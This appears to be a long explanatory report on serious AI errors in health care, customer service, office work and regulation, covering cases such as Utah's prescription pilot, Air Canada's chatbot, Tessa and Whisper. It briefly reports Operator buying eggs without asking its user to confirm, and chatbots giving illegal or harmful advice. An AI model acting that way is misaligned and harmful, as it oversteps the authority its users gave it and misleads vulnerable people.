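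Asking a second model may be an easy remedy. Shin gave 24 of the scenarios to a second model with an open question about what else mattered, and it restored every omitted finding. Wu and colleagues also found that a model did 2.6 points better on their severity-weighted score when another company's model reviewed its answer than when it reviewed its own. This modest gain fits the earlier evidence that models from different companies share many, but not all, errors.

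Adding a doctor also helps, though less than one might hope. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 American physicians wrote better plans with GPT-5.4 than without AI, but often left out its good advice. Even with GPT-5.4, their plans scored below those of many AI systems working alone.

### When the patient is the only reader

A patient who asks a chatbot for advice has no clinician to add what the chatbot leaves out. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four chatbots gave unsafe answers to 5% to 13% of 222 patient questions. The chatbots included GPT-4o and Llama 3, and current models probably do better. The figures cover unsafe answers of every kind, so they don't measure how often a chatbot misses an emergency.

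As with companion chatbots, the people in most danger are a small share of users. Suppose a chatbot answers a million health questions a day and one in 200 comes from someone who needs emergency care. If it tells 5% of those people to wait, it gives dangerous advice 250 times a day.

The developer could make the chatbot more cautious, but that would cause more false alarms. If it wrongly sent 1% of the other users to hospital, nearly 10,000 people a day would make a needless trip, and some would delay the treatment of people who really were in danger. Patients who receive many false warnings may also start to ignore them.

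Shin's experiment suggests a further risk when people ask about the wrong thing, as they often do, though it involved scan reports and not patients. Someone who asks which antacid works best for a burning chest has set a narrow task, but the most important reply may be that the pain could come from the heart. Developers should therefore test health chatbots with questions that never mention an emergency, as well as with textbook descriptions of a heart attack.

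### Utah's prescription trial

In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI system renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The Utah Department of Commerce, in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), said the state's programme with Doctronic, a health start-up, would let people with chronic conditions renew their drugs faster. A patient goes online, where the AI system checks their eligibility and history and asks the questions a doctor would ask. Approved renewals go straight to the pharmacy and cost the patient $4 each.

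Doctronic's executives told Fierce Healthcare that they chose prescription renewals to minimise risk and automate clerical work (*Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*). They described the task as low-stakes, but more carefully than Shazeer did, because the pilot came with limits. *Utah becomes first state to pilot AI for prescription renewals* (techdatorom, 2026) lists the drugs covered and excluded, and *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes the checks by doctors.

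| Limit | What it helps with | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Only 190 routine drugs, with no controlled substances, ADHD drugs, pain drugs or injectables | Addiction, misuse and some of the most dangerous drugs | An ordinary drug that has become unsafe for one patient |
| Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug | Common errors, before they reach anyone | Errors rarer than about one in 80 |
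| Doctors review a random sample of about 10% after that | Errors that become more common over time | Most individual errors, since nobody reviews the other 90% |

The one in 80 comes from the rule of three. If doctors find no dangerous renewals among the first 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Reviewing 250 renewals is a sensible way to catch an obviously bad system, but a clean result is weak evidence for letting a system work alone. To show that fewer than one renewal in 10,000 is dangerous, doctors would need to review 30,000 without finding a dangerous one. If they review 10% of renewals, the system would have to process 300,000 to reach that number, and more if the reviewers miss some errors.

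Doctronic says its system matches doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). That figure doesn't show how many of the disagreements could put someone in hospital. A disagreement may be harmless, or the doctor may be the one who was wrong.

Much depends on what information the system has about the patient. Suppose a woman takes a blood-pressure drug that can harm a fetus, and has become pregnant since her last prescription. If she knows she is pregnant and the system's questionnaire covers pregnancy, the system will stop the renewal. If she doesn't know yet, a doctor might also renew the drug. But if a recent test result in her medical record shows the pregnancy, only a prescriber who can see the record will catch it.

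In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to the patient's record. It weighed the advantages of seeing the record against how little information American prescribers routinely have when they renew a drug. That comparison is a fair way to decide whether the pilot is worse than normal care, but it is a weaker reason not to add a safeguard that normal care often lacks.

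Allowing an AI program to handle prescriptions does not by itself decide who pays if a patient is hurt. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah officials waived the licensing rules that would normally prevent this, and that the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Usually the patient would sue the prescriber. When the system renews a drug alone, no individual doctor has made the decision, so a claim would most naturally fall on Doctronic, the company that signed the agreement with the state. A small company's ability to pay then matters as much as its legal duty, particularly if one fault affects many patients at once.

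Utah's doctors have objected to the state's AI prescription pilot. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the medical licensing board signed a letter of concern, and the state replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). By July the board wanted the pilot halted (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). Doctors have a financial interest in keeping prescribing to themselves, but they also see the patients whose routine prescriptions went wrong.

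The pilot's design is sound because it starts with the safer drugs and has doctors check renewals at first. But its numbers are too small to justify full autonomy, and the *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) runs for only 12 months. A better second stage would compare hospital admissions among its patients with those among similar people who renewed through a clinic, including people who ran out of drugs while waiting for an appointment.

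### Patients who wait and patients whom the average hides

The case against delaying medical AI is strongest where care is poor or absent. Agweyu and colleagues report that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. AI Consult's model cost Penda about four cents per patient. Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed.

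Korom and colleagues describe a death that illustrates the possible harm of waiting to adopt a tool. A young adult came to a Penda clinic with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, and saw a clinician from the group without AI Consult. The tool was running in the background for comparison and produced several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. The patient died. Nobody can know whether the alerts would have changed the outcome, but the reviewers thought the death was potentially preventable. In the group with the tool, an infant with low oxygen died early in the study, when red alerts did not appear reliably.

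In NOHARM's cases, doing nothing had the potential for severe harm 37% of the time, more than following the advice of any model tested. Even the worst of those models might therefore be an improvement for someone who can't reach a specialist, but doing nothing is the wrong comparison for someone who can.

The opposing argument is that an average improvement can hide additional deaths in a small group. Suppose a million patients receive ordinary care, and 100 of them die preventable deaths each year, spread evenly across the population. An AI system cuts the total to 60, but 30 of those deaths are among 20,000 patients with an unusual condition, up from about two. Preventable deaths have fallen by 40% overall, but the risk for this group has risen 15-fold.

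Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, describe systems for reading wrist X-rays that raised far too many false alarms when researchers tried them on children, whose bones still have growth plates. At a hospital that treats mostly adults, these errors might barely affect the system's average performance.

In the invented example, the two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Anyone who looked at the group of 20,000 patients separately would easily notice 30 deaths where two were expected. If clinics then kept those patients on ordinary care and used the system for everyone else, total deaths would fall from 60 to 32 a year. Rejecting the system entirely would result in 68 more deaths a year than this, and using it on everyone would result in 28 more. The decision is harder when a group is too small for the extra deaths to stand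 out, or when nobody has thought to examine it.

### Comparing AI with human error

Human doctors make many severe errors. Sánchez cites estimates that about 5% of American adult outpatients experience a diagnostic error each year, and that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people a year in the United States. Like the record of human drivers, this record is a reason not to demand that the AI never cause severe harm.

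But a human error rate is only a useful comparison for AI if both rates use the same definition of error and similar patients. Korom and colleagues' results imply that raters found diagnostic errors in about 35% of Penda visits without the tool, seven times the American rate. Differences in training and equipment may explain some of that gap, and different definitions of error surely explain some too. An AI system that erred in 10% of cases would have a much lower error rate than the Penda clinicians but twice the American rate.

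Even a fair comparison of rates leaves out correlated errors. The early version of AI Consult sometimes treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that can be normal at Nairobi's altitude. That mistake is mild, but a more dangerous one could have reached all 16 of Penda's clinics on the same day. The shared system is also easier to fix, because engineers can correct a prompt for every clinic at once, while a hospital has to retrain its doctors one by one.

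The comparison also depends on who would otherwise do the job. A Kenyan patient may have a choice between a clinical officer alone and one with AI Consult, and a Swedish woman between two radiologists and one with software. In Utah, some patients would otherwise see a doctor who knows them well, and others would go without their pills. An AI system with the same error rate for all of these Utah patients could be safer than the care some would otherwise get and more dangerous than the care others would get.

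## When do customer service and office tasks cause serious harm?

Most customer service errors cost little, and the company can refund the customer. Suppose a shop's chatbot answers 100,000 questions a month, saving $3 on each, but gets 3% wrong, and each wrong answer costs the shop a $20 refund. The shop saves $300,000 a month and refunds $60,000, and the chatbot would pay for itself at any error rate below 15%. That threshold assumes that each error costs $20 and that customers get their money back.

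Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about the airline's discount for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Its reply linked to the real policy, which excluded completed trips. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied within a week, but the airline refused the discount.

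In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means giving misleading information through a lack of reasonable care. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't responsible for what its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, told customers. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. The airline had to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the software may not have been a language model.

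Compensation repaired the harm, but only after 15 months, and only because Moffatt had kept a screenshot and persisted. If the chatbot had misled 10,000 customers by the same amount, they would have lost $6.5 million in total. If 1% of them had brought a case, the airline would have paid about $81,000. A company that measures harm by the claims it pays could therefore underestimate it 80-fold.

Two well-known reversals on AI in customer service involved poor service, not serious harm. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer chats in the first month. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cutting costs had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting human agents again while keeping the assistant. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia apologised and withdrew 45 job cuts that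 it had linked to a new voice bot, after the staff union said that calls were increasing.

There is also good evidence that AI can improve this work. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gave them a tool that suggested replies. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most. But a person still sent every reply, and the study measured everyday performance, so it provides little evidence about rare errors by a bot that works alone.

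### Money, personal data and the law

Errors get more expensive when a bot can spend money. Rabanser and colleagues mention a 2025 case in which Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites, bought a dozen eggs for about $31 without asking its user to confirm. An agent that skipped the same step while paying a company's suppliers could lose thousands of times as much. Here too, a spending limit enforced by ordinary software would cap the loss.

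Personal data is harder to protect because a harmful answer may be correct. Suppose a man gives a shop's chatbot his former partner's name and order number, and asks where the parcel is going. If the partner has moved to get away from him, the correct address is more dangerous than a wrong one.

New York City's chatbot gave business owners advice about the law. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023) presented it as a way to help them deal with government. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) describes tests from 2024 in which it told users that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers and that shops could refuse cash, all of which was illegal. The tests don't show how many owners followed the advice. If any did, much of the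 harm would have fallen on waiters and tenants, who might never have learned that a chatbot was involved.

City officials had considered this risk. According to The Markup (2024), Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small businesses, mentioned Air Canada's chatbot during a panel discussion and said, "That can't happen to government." Yet Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that the city kept its chatbot online after reporters published the errors. THE CITY (2024) found that the website now urged users to double-check the answers and not to treat them as legal advice. People who have to double-check the answers have little reason to use a chatbot meant to explain the rules.

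New York City's technology office put the chatbot's accuracy consistently above 95%, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). The auditors objected that the office had left some questions out of the calculation. With all questions included, the rates for August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%.

Neither figure separates illegal advice from a failure to answer, and by 2025 many of the recorded failures were failures to answer. In one set of 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, it gave no answer to 23. Getting no answer about rubbish collection wastes a minute of someone's time, but a confident wrong answer about tips may lead them to break the law. The city appeared to have restricted the questions the chatbot would answer, which may have made it both safer and less useful.

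User ratings were no more reliable. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The technology office divided the negative ratings by the total number of questions and got about 2%, which assumes everyone who didn't rate an answer was satisfied. The auditors divided them by the number of ratings and got 71%, but annoyed people may be more likely to leave a rating.

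Zohran Mamdani, the new mayor, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said the city could save money by cutting it. It cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026, nearly two years after the first reports of illegal advice.

### Tessa and the eating-disorder helpline

Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues originally built the chatbot Tessa to deliver scripted lessons to women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder, as they describe in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (2022). Their screening survey turned away people who already seemed to have an eating disorder and told them how to reach human help, including the helpline of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity.

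Scripts could also go wrong. When Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, one said it was when they were underweight and could see their bones. Tessa's scripted reply praised the user for recognising "a moment when you felt confident in your skin". But the team read the conversations every month and could rewrite a bad line once they had found it. After many corrections, they found only a few minor errors in another 26,305 lines of user comments.

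In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that used generative AI to write new answers. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change, while NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said nobody had told the charity. In March 2023 Thompson told volunteers that the human helpline would close and that NEDA would offer Tessa as a "fully automated resource". The helpline's staff had recently voted to unionise, according to CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice*. Thompson later said that the decisions about the helpline and the chatbot had been separate, but people who would have phoned the helpline were now likely to try Tessa, even though its designers had sent such people to the helpline.

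Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried Tessa that May. It suggested that she lose one or two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Many weight-loss programmes tell healthy adults much the same thing, so the answer might have passed a general test of health advice. But such advice can encourage the illness in someone with an eating disorder. NEDA disabled Tessa within a day of receiving Maxwell's screenshots.

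NEDA and Cass had earlier warnings. In October 2022 the head of another eating-disorder organisation complained that Tessa was telling users to replace "unhealthy" snacks, and early in 2023 the generative feature produced an answer outside NEDA's guidelines. Cass fixed the answers each time. Fixing individual answers works for a script, but a generative model can give the same bad advice in different words. About 2,500 people had used Tessa, and Gizmodo notes that outsiders can't tell how many received harmful advice.

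Chatbots can still be useful to people with eating disorders. Sharp, Marini and colleagues (2026), in *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, studied a scripted chatbot on the websites of Canada's National Eating Disorder Information Centre and an Australian university. When JEM can't match a message to a script, it tells the user and lists crisis services. Canadian users who filled in a survey gave it an average of 78.8 out of 100 for satisfaction, and users reported no adverse events in 8,194 sessions across both countries. However, Sharp and colleagues were evaluating a chatbot they had built, and an anonymous user whose condition got worse might never report it. Even if users had reported every adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 2,700 sessions, by the rule of three.

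ED ESSI, another scripted chatbot, had a stronger result. It was designed for people on waiting lists for treatment, and Sharp and colleagues report that it reduced symptoms in a randomised trial. So even people who are already ill can benefit from a chatbot designed for them.

### Invented sentences in medical records

Readers can correct many mistakes in transcription, which looks like clerical work, but invented sentences are harder to catch. Someone who reads "orchestra violence" will probably guess that the speaker said "violins", while an invented sentence gives no such clue.

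In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's speech-to-text model, Whisper, on 13,140 short clips from interviews with 437 people. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers ran every clip twice in spring 2023, looked for extra text that differed between the two runs, and checked the results by hand. Whisper invented text for 187 clips, or 1.4%. The true number is probably higher, because this method misses any invented text that was identical in both runs.

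The researchers judged that 38% of the transcripts with invented text contained harmful inventions, such as descriptions of violence or made-up illnesses. One speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people. Whisper invented text for 1.7% of the clips from speakers with aphasia, compared with 1.2% of the others, probably because people with aphasia pause for longer. The errors therefore more often affected people who may already find it hard to correct a false record.

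Whisper soon improved, and when the researchers reran the same 187 clips that December, it invented text for only 12. They found no comparable inventions by five competing companies' services on these clips and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. That conclusion is too strong, because they had selected the clips on which Whisper failed, and another service might fail on different ones.

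Whisper still sometimes writes text for recordings that contain no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which one of Whisper's larger versions did this for 40.3% of such recordings. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that developers have trained other models on Whisper's transcripts, so its defects can spread to products that don't use Whisper.

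Fortune (2024) reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a transcription tool that Nabla built on Whisper, although OpenAI advised against using Whisper where errors could affect important decisions. Nabla's tool also deleted the recordings for "data safety reasons", according to Slashdot's *Researchers Say AI Tool Used in Hospitals Invents Things* (2024). Deleting them protects patients' privacy but prevents anyone from checking a suspicious sentence against what the patient said.

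*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) is a better source on medical visits, which Koenecke and colleagues did not test. Thirty-one doctors at the University of California, Davis, tried an AI scribe in 2024. The scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. The doctors checked 356 drafts from their own visits.

| What the doctors found | Share of drafts |
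|---|---|
| Something important was missing | 18% |
| Something was invented | 11.5% |
| Something from the visit was wrong or attributed to the wrong person | 9.3% |
| At least one error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it | 5.3% |

The serious errors included an instruction to take aspirin that the doctor had never given, and a false statement that a patient had diabetes. If the sample was typical, about 400 of the pilot's 7,545 drafts had a serious error. The rate could be different elsewhere, because the doctors had volunteered to try the scribe and graded drafts from their own visits. Taylor and colleagues did not measure how many serious errors remained in the final notes. The doctors changed nothing in 14.9% of the 960 drafts with editing data. This doesn't prove that anyone approved a note unread, because two-thirds of the graded drafts had no reported problems.

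Ontario approved 20 AI scribes for its doctors to buy. According to *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*, nine of them invented patient information in the province's tests, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed details about mental health. These numbers count products that failed at least once, so they don't measure how often a doctor would see an error. Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that the tests were several years old and that newer scribes are better.

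105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026) reports that the responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, defended the scribes by saying that practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision. Doctors are better placed to do this than most reviewers of AI output because they were in the room. In the California pilot, they typically checked a draft about four hours after the visit. But a surgeon who reads the note two years later can't remember the conversation and may have no recording to consult. The false record of diabetes could then affect the choice of drug or anaesthetic.

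### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used a simple automated rule rather than a learned model, shows how much harm a routine calculation can do when a government applies it to hundreds of thousands of people. An AI system that handles benefits, bills or refunds could repeat an error in the same way.

Between 2015 and 2019, the government ran a scheme to find people it had overpaid in welfare. The correct payment depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed income for the whole year. The scheme often divided the year's income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

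Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and spent the second half on benefits with no income. Averaging spreads those earnings over the whole year at $1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation produces a debt that the person doesn't owe. The rule works only for people with steady wages, and people with irregular work are more likely to need benefits.

People who disputed a debt had to find payslips or bank statements that were sometimes years old. From 2017, some won at a tribunal, but the government did not appeal and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so each win helped one person and the rule stayed in place. The government did not concede that such debts were unlawful until November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato.

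When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at about 1.76 billion Australian dollars, claimed from roughly 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid $751 million. The government could return that money, but it could not undo the harm its demands had done to people's lives. A royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government claimed debts from them. The commission's 2023 report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

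Robodebt was arguably a failure of government rather than software. Officials had received legal advice before the scheme began that averaging could be unlawful, and the computer did what they had designed it to do. Robodebt therefore doesn't show how often AI makes mistakes, but it does show that an organisation can keep a harmful system running for years after people have complained. A more capable system would not necessarily have prevented this.

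AI errors in office work can also affect decisions made by people who never used the AI. Pan and colleagues describe a report on automated penalties in the welfare system that the consultancy Deloitte Australia prepared for the government. It contained references to works that don't exist and an invented quotation attributed to the judge in Amato's case. Deloitte corrected the report and refunded part of its fee. An official who relied on it before the correction could have misunderstood the law that protects welfare recipients.

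### Five ways a low-stakes framing fails

These cases suggest five ways in which a use that looks harmless before release can turn out not to be.

| How the framing fails | Example | What to ask before release |
|---|---|---|
| A vulnerable minority uses the product | Ordinary diet advice reaches someone with an eating disorder | Who could be hurt by an answer that suits most people? |
| The use drifts | Tessa gains a generative feature and stands in for a human helpline | Which changes to the software, its users or the service around it would require new tests? |
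| The output feeds a weightier decision | A false diagnosis in a visit note reaches a surgeon | Who will rely on this later, and what can they check it against? |
| The same error repeats at scale | One averaging rule produces hundreds of thousands of debts | How many people would an error reach before someone stopped it? |
| Victims can't easily appeal | A tenant loses a flat because a landlord followed a chatbot's advice | Can the injured person discover the error, prove it and get it reversed? |

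One risk factor doesn't make a use dangerous. A spelling mistake repeated in a million emails does little harm, and almost any office document might inform some later decision. The danger grows when several factors combine. Robodebt repeated one error at scale, often against people with little money, and made them prove that a mistake had been made.

Drift is the hardest to guard against, because the original judgment may have been correct. Chan and colleagues had good reason to think their scripted program was safe for the women they designed it for. Before NEDA offered Tessa to the helpline's callers, someone needed to ask whether that judgment still applied, but neither NEDA nor Cass seems to have considered this its job.

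Incidents like these don't show what share of customer service and office uses are dangerous, and that share may well be small. A shop can probably let a chatbot answer questions about opening hours with little testing, as long as the chatbot can't look up a customer's address.

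## How do laws, regulators and insurers sort AI uses by risk?

Most laws sort AI systems by what their makers intend them to do. The European Union therefore applies strict rules to cancer-detection software and light ones to most companion chatbots and coding agents. Insurers have more reason to consider worst cases because they pay for them. In 2026, some began excluding injuries caused by generative AI from ordinary business policies.

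### Four levels of risk in Europe

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, much as safety engineers do. But lawmakers mostly assessed this risk in advance, for whole kinds of use, and a company looks up the result. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide, describes four risk levels. The dates below reflect the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the law firm Cooley says came into force on 27 July 2026.

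| Level | Examples | Main requirement | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, harmful manipulation, apps that make fake nude images of real people | Nobody may sell or use them | 2 February 2025, or 2 December 2026 for the fake-nude apps |
| High-risk | CV sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring; AI in products such as surgical robots | Risk management, testing, records and human oversight | 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in products |
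| Transparency only | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with a machine or with AI-made content | 2 August 2026, though older systems had until 2 December to start marking their content |
| Minimal or no risk | Spam filters | Nothing specific | None |

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, based on what a model can do. The next table shows where four products from earlier sections would usually fall.

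| Product | Level under the AI Act | Worst plausible error |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | Transparency only | It encourages a user to die |
| Coding agent | Minimal, or transparency only | It deletes a company's data, if it has access |
| Diagnostic tool | High-risk, as a medical product | It misses a treatable cancer |
| Customer service bot | Transparency only | It gives a stalker an address, if it can look one up |

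The companion chatbot is the most obvious mismatch. Telling a desperate user that a character is a machine doesn't make its replies safer. If a companion manipulates people into serious harm, a regulator could try to apply the ban on manipulation, but would have to prove that the company broke it. The Act has little between disclosure and that ban to cover a companion that gives unsafe replies without manipulating anyone.

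By contrast, the Act treats exam scoring as high-risk even though one wrong mark seldom does permanent harm, because the Act protects people's rights as well as their safety. This is reasonable, since a biased program could turn away thousands of qualified applicants without making any single error that looked severe.

The Act also exempts some systems on the high-risk list if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work. Exempting a program that puts job applications in date order is reasonable, but exempting one that summarises them is riskier, because a manager who reads only the summaries can't notice what they leave out.

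### Two scales for medical software

In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, proposed sorting medical software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output influences the decision. Software may inform a clinician, drive the next step (for instance, by flagging who needs a scan), or diagnose or treat the patient directly. These two factors place software in categories I to IV, with IV the most serious.

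| Patient's condition | Informs | Drives the next step | Diagnoses or treats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Not serious | I | I | II |

A program that diagnoses a serious eye disease on its own would be in category III, while one that only gives a doctor background information about the disease would be in category I. These categories are closer than the AI Act's list to sorting by severe errors, because they depend on both the possible harm and the chance for someone to intervene. But they don't depend on exposure, so a program has the same category whether it serves ten patients or ten million.

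The scale for weight also assumes that clinicians judge the software's advice independently. But in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even the most experienced radiologists did far worse after a wrong suggestion. A program can therefore influence a diagnosis much more than its category implies.

Under both medical-device law and the AI Act, how a product is regulated depends heavily on its intended purpose. A general chatbot usually falls outside medical-device law if its maker doesn't offer it for diagnosis, even when thousands of people ask it about chest pain.

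### "High-impact" AI in American agencies

American federal agencies follow a 2025 memorandum from OMB, the White House's budget office. It classifies AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects interests such as civil rights, access to housing or benefits, health and safety, critical infrastructure, or valuable government assets. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, this single category replaced the Biden administration's separate categories for rights and safety.

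The memorandum lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, controlling the movement of vehicles that could seriously injure someone, and deciding who gets benefits. An official who thinks a system is an exception must explain why in writing, and the agency generally has to publish a summary.

An agency must test a high-impact system before using it, have someone who didn't help develop it review the risk assessment, and monitor the results. Where appropriate, people must be able to appeal to a human. An agency must stop using a noncompliant system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. One permitted reason is that compliance would unacceptably obstruct critical operations, so waivers could exempt some of the systems whose errors could be most severe.

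Human oversight doesn't remove a system from the high-impact category, which is sensible because reviewers often miss rare errors. The memorandum also calls for reassessment when a system's context or purpose changes significantly. A similar rule at NEDA would have required a new assessment of Tessa before the charity offered it in place of a helpline.

Other parts of the test are easier to avoid. An agency might argue that a program's risk score isn't a "principal basis" for its decisions because an official signs each one, even if the official almost always agrees with the score. OMB's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows human-written rules. Robodebt's averaging formula was such a rule, so an American agency could use it without triggering these safeguards.

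Like the AI Act, and unlike engineering integrity levels, the memorandum sets no maximum failure rate. An agency can complete every required step and still not know whether a severe error happens once in 1,000 decisions or once in a million.

### How companion chatbots got their own laws

Several American states have moved companion chatbots from one legal category to another. When Character.AI opened its app to the public in 2022, companies could treat companion chatbots much like any other entertainment app. New York enacted a law on them, *New York Senate Bill S3008C*, in May 2025, and California followed in October with *Senate Bill No. 243*. The table compares the two laws.

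| | New York | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship | Systems capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship |
| Suicide and self-harm | Make reasonable efforts to detect warning signs and refer the user to crisis services | Have a protocol to prevent harmful content and refer the user to crisis services |
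| Reminders that it is a machine | Everyone, at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours | Known minors, every three hours; others, if they could reasonably be misled |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

The definitions could lead to different results for the same product. New York exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A company could argue that this exempts a general assistant, even one some users treat as a friend. SB 243 exempts bots used *only* for such purposes, so the same assistant is less likely to qualify. But its scope is also unclear, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns of continuing uncertainty about general-purpose products.

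SB 243 exempts a chatbot in a video game only if its replies are limited to the game and it can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A company therefore can't avoid the law just by calling its product a game.

Neither law specifies how many crises a chatbot must detect. From July 2027, companies in California must report how many times they referred users to crisis services, but they don't have to estimate how many crises they missed. A report of 10,000 referrals would therefore not show whether the chatbot missed a few people or another 10,000.

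The fines may also be too small to change what a large company does. In New York, a single violation that lasted all year would cost at most about $5.5 million, roughly what Character.AI earned in its best month. California's private lawsuits could cost far more if many users sued, but each user would have to show an injury caused by a violation.

California went much further on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher (2026), *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. According to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the bill lawmakers passed requires companies to assess the risks before they release a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, submit to independent audits, and tell a parent about a credible threat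 of imminent self-harm. Companies can also be liable if they don't take reasonable measures to prevent certain outputs to children, including encouragement of self-harm, excessive flattery, and manipulation that isolates a child from family and friends.

SB 1119 comes much closer to sorting by severe errors, because it names the outputs lawmakers fear and attaches liability to them. But it protects only children, so an adult in crisis still depends mainly on the weaker requirements of SB 243.

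Eichen and Leong report in *Chatbot laws* that 11 states had passed laws on chatbots that deal with consumers by June 2026. Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

Much of the enforcement so far has relied on older laws. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) describes states using their existing rules on consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising. Eight states sued OpenAI in October under laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. Italy fined the company behind Replika €5 million under data-protection law, partly over its age checks (Mills, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, 2026). General laws can apply to a product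 before anyone has created a category for it, but a ban on deceptive advertising doesn't specify how safe a chatbot has to be.

### Insurance as a price on the tail

An insurer has to estimate how often severe errors happen and how much they cost, so its premium puts a price on the risk of those errors. For example, an insurer might cover 1,000 companies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an AI error that costs $1 million. The expected loss is $1,000 per company per year. If the errors are independent, a $5 million reserve would cover every claim in all but about one year in 1,700. If investors want an 8% annual return on that reserve, it adds $400 to each premium, for a total of $1,400 before administrative costs.

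Now suppose that all the companies rely on one model, so a failure would hit all of them at once. The expected loss is still $1,000 per company, but the insurer needs $1 billion in reserve. At 8%, that adds $80,000 to each premium. A large insurer would charge less, because the same reserve could also back unrelated risks such as hurricanes. But hardly anyone would pay close to $81,000 for $1 million of cover, so the insurer may prefer to exclude the risk.

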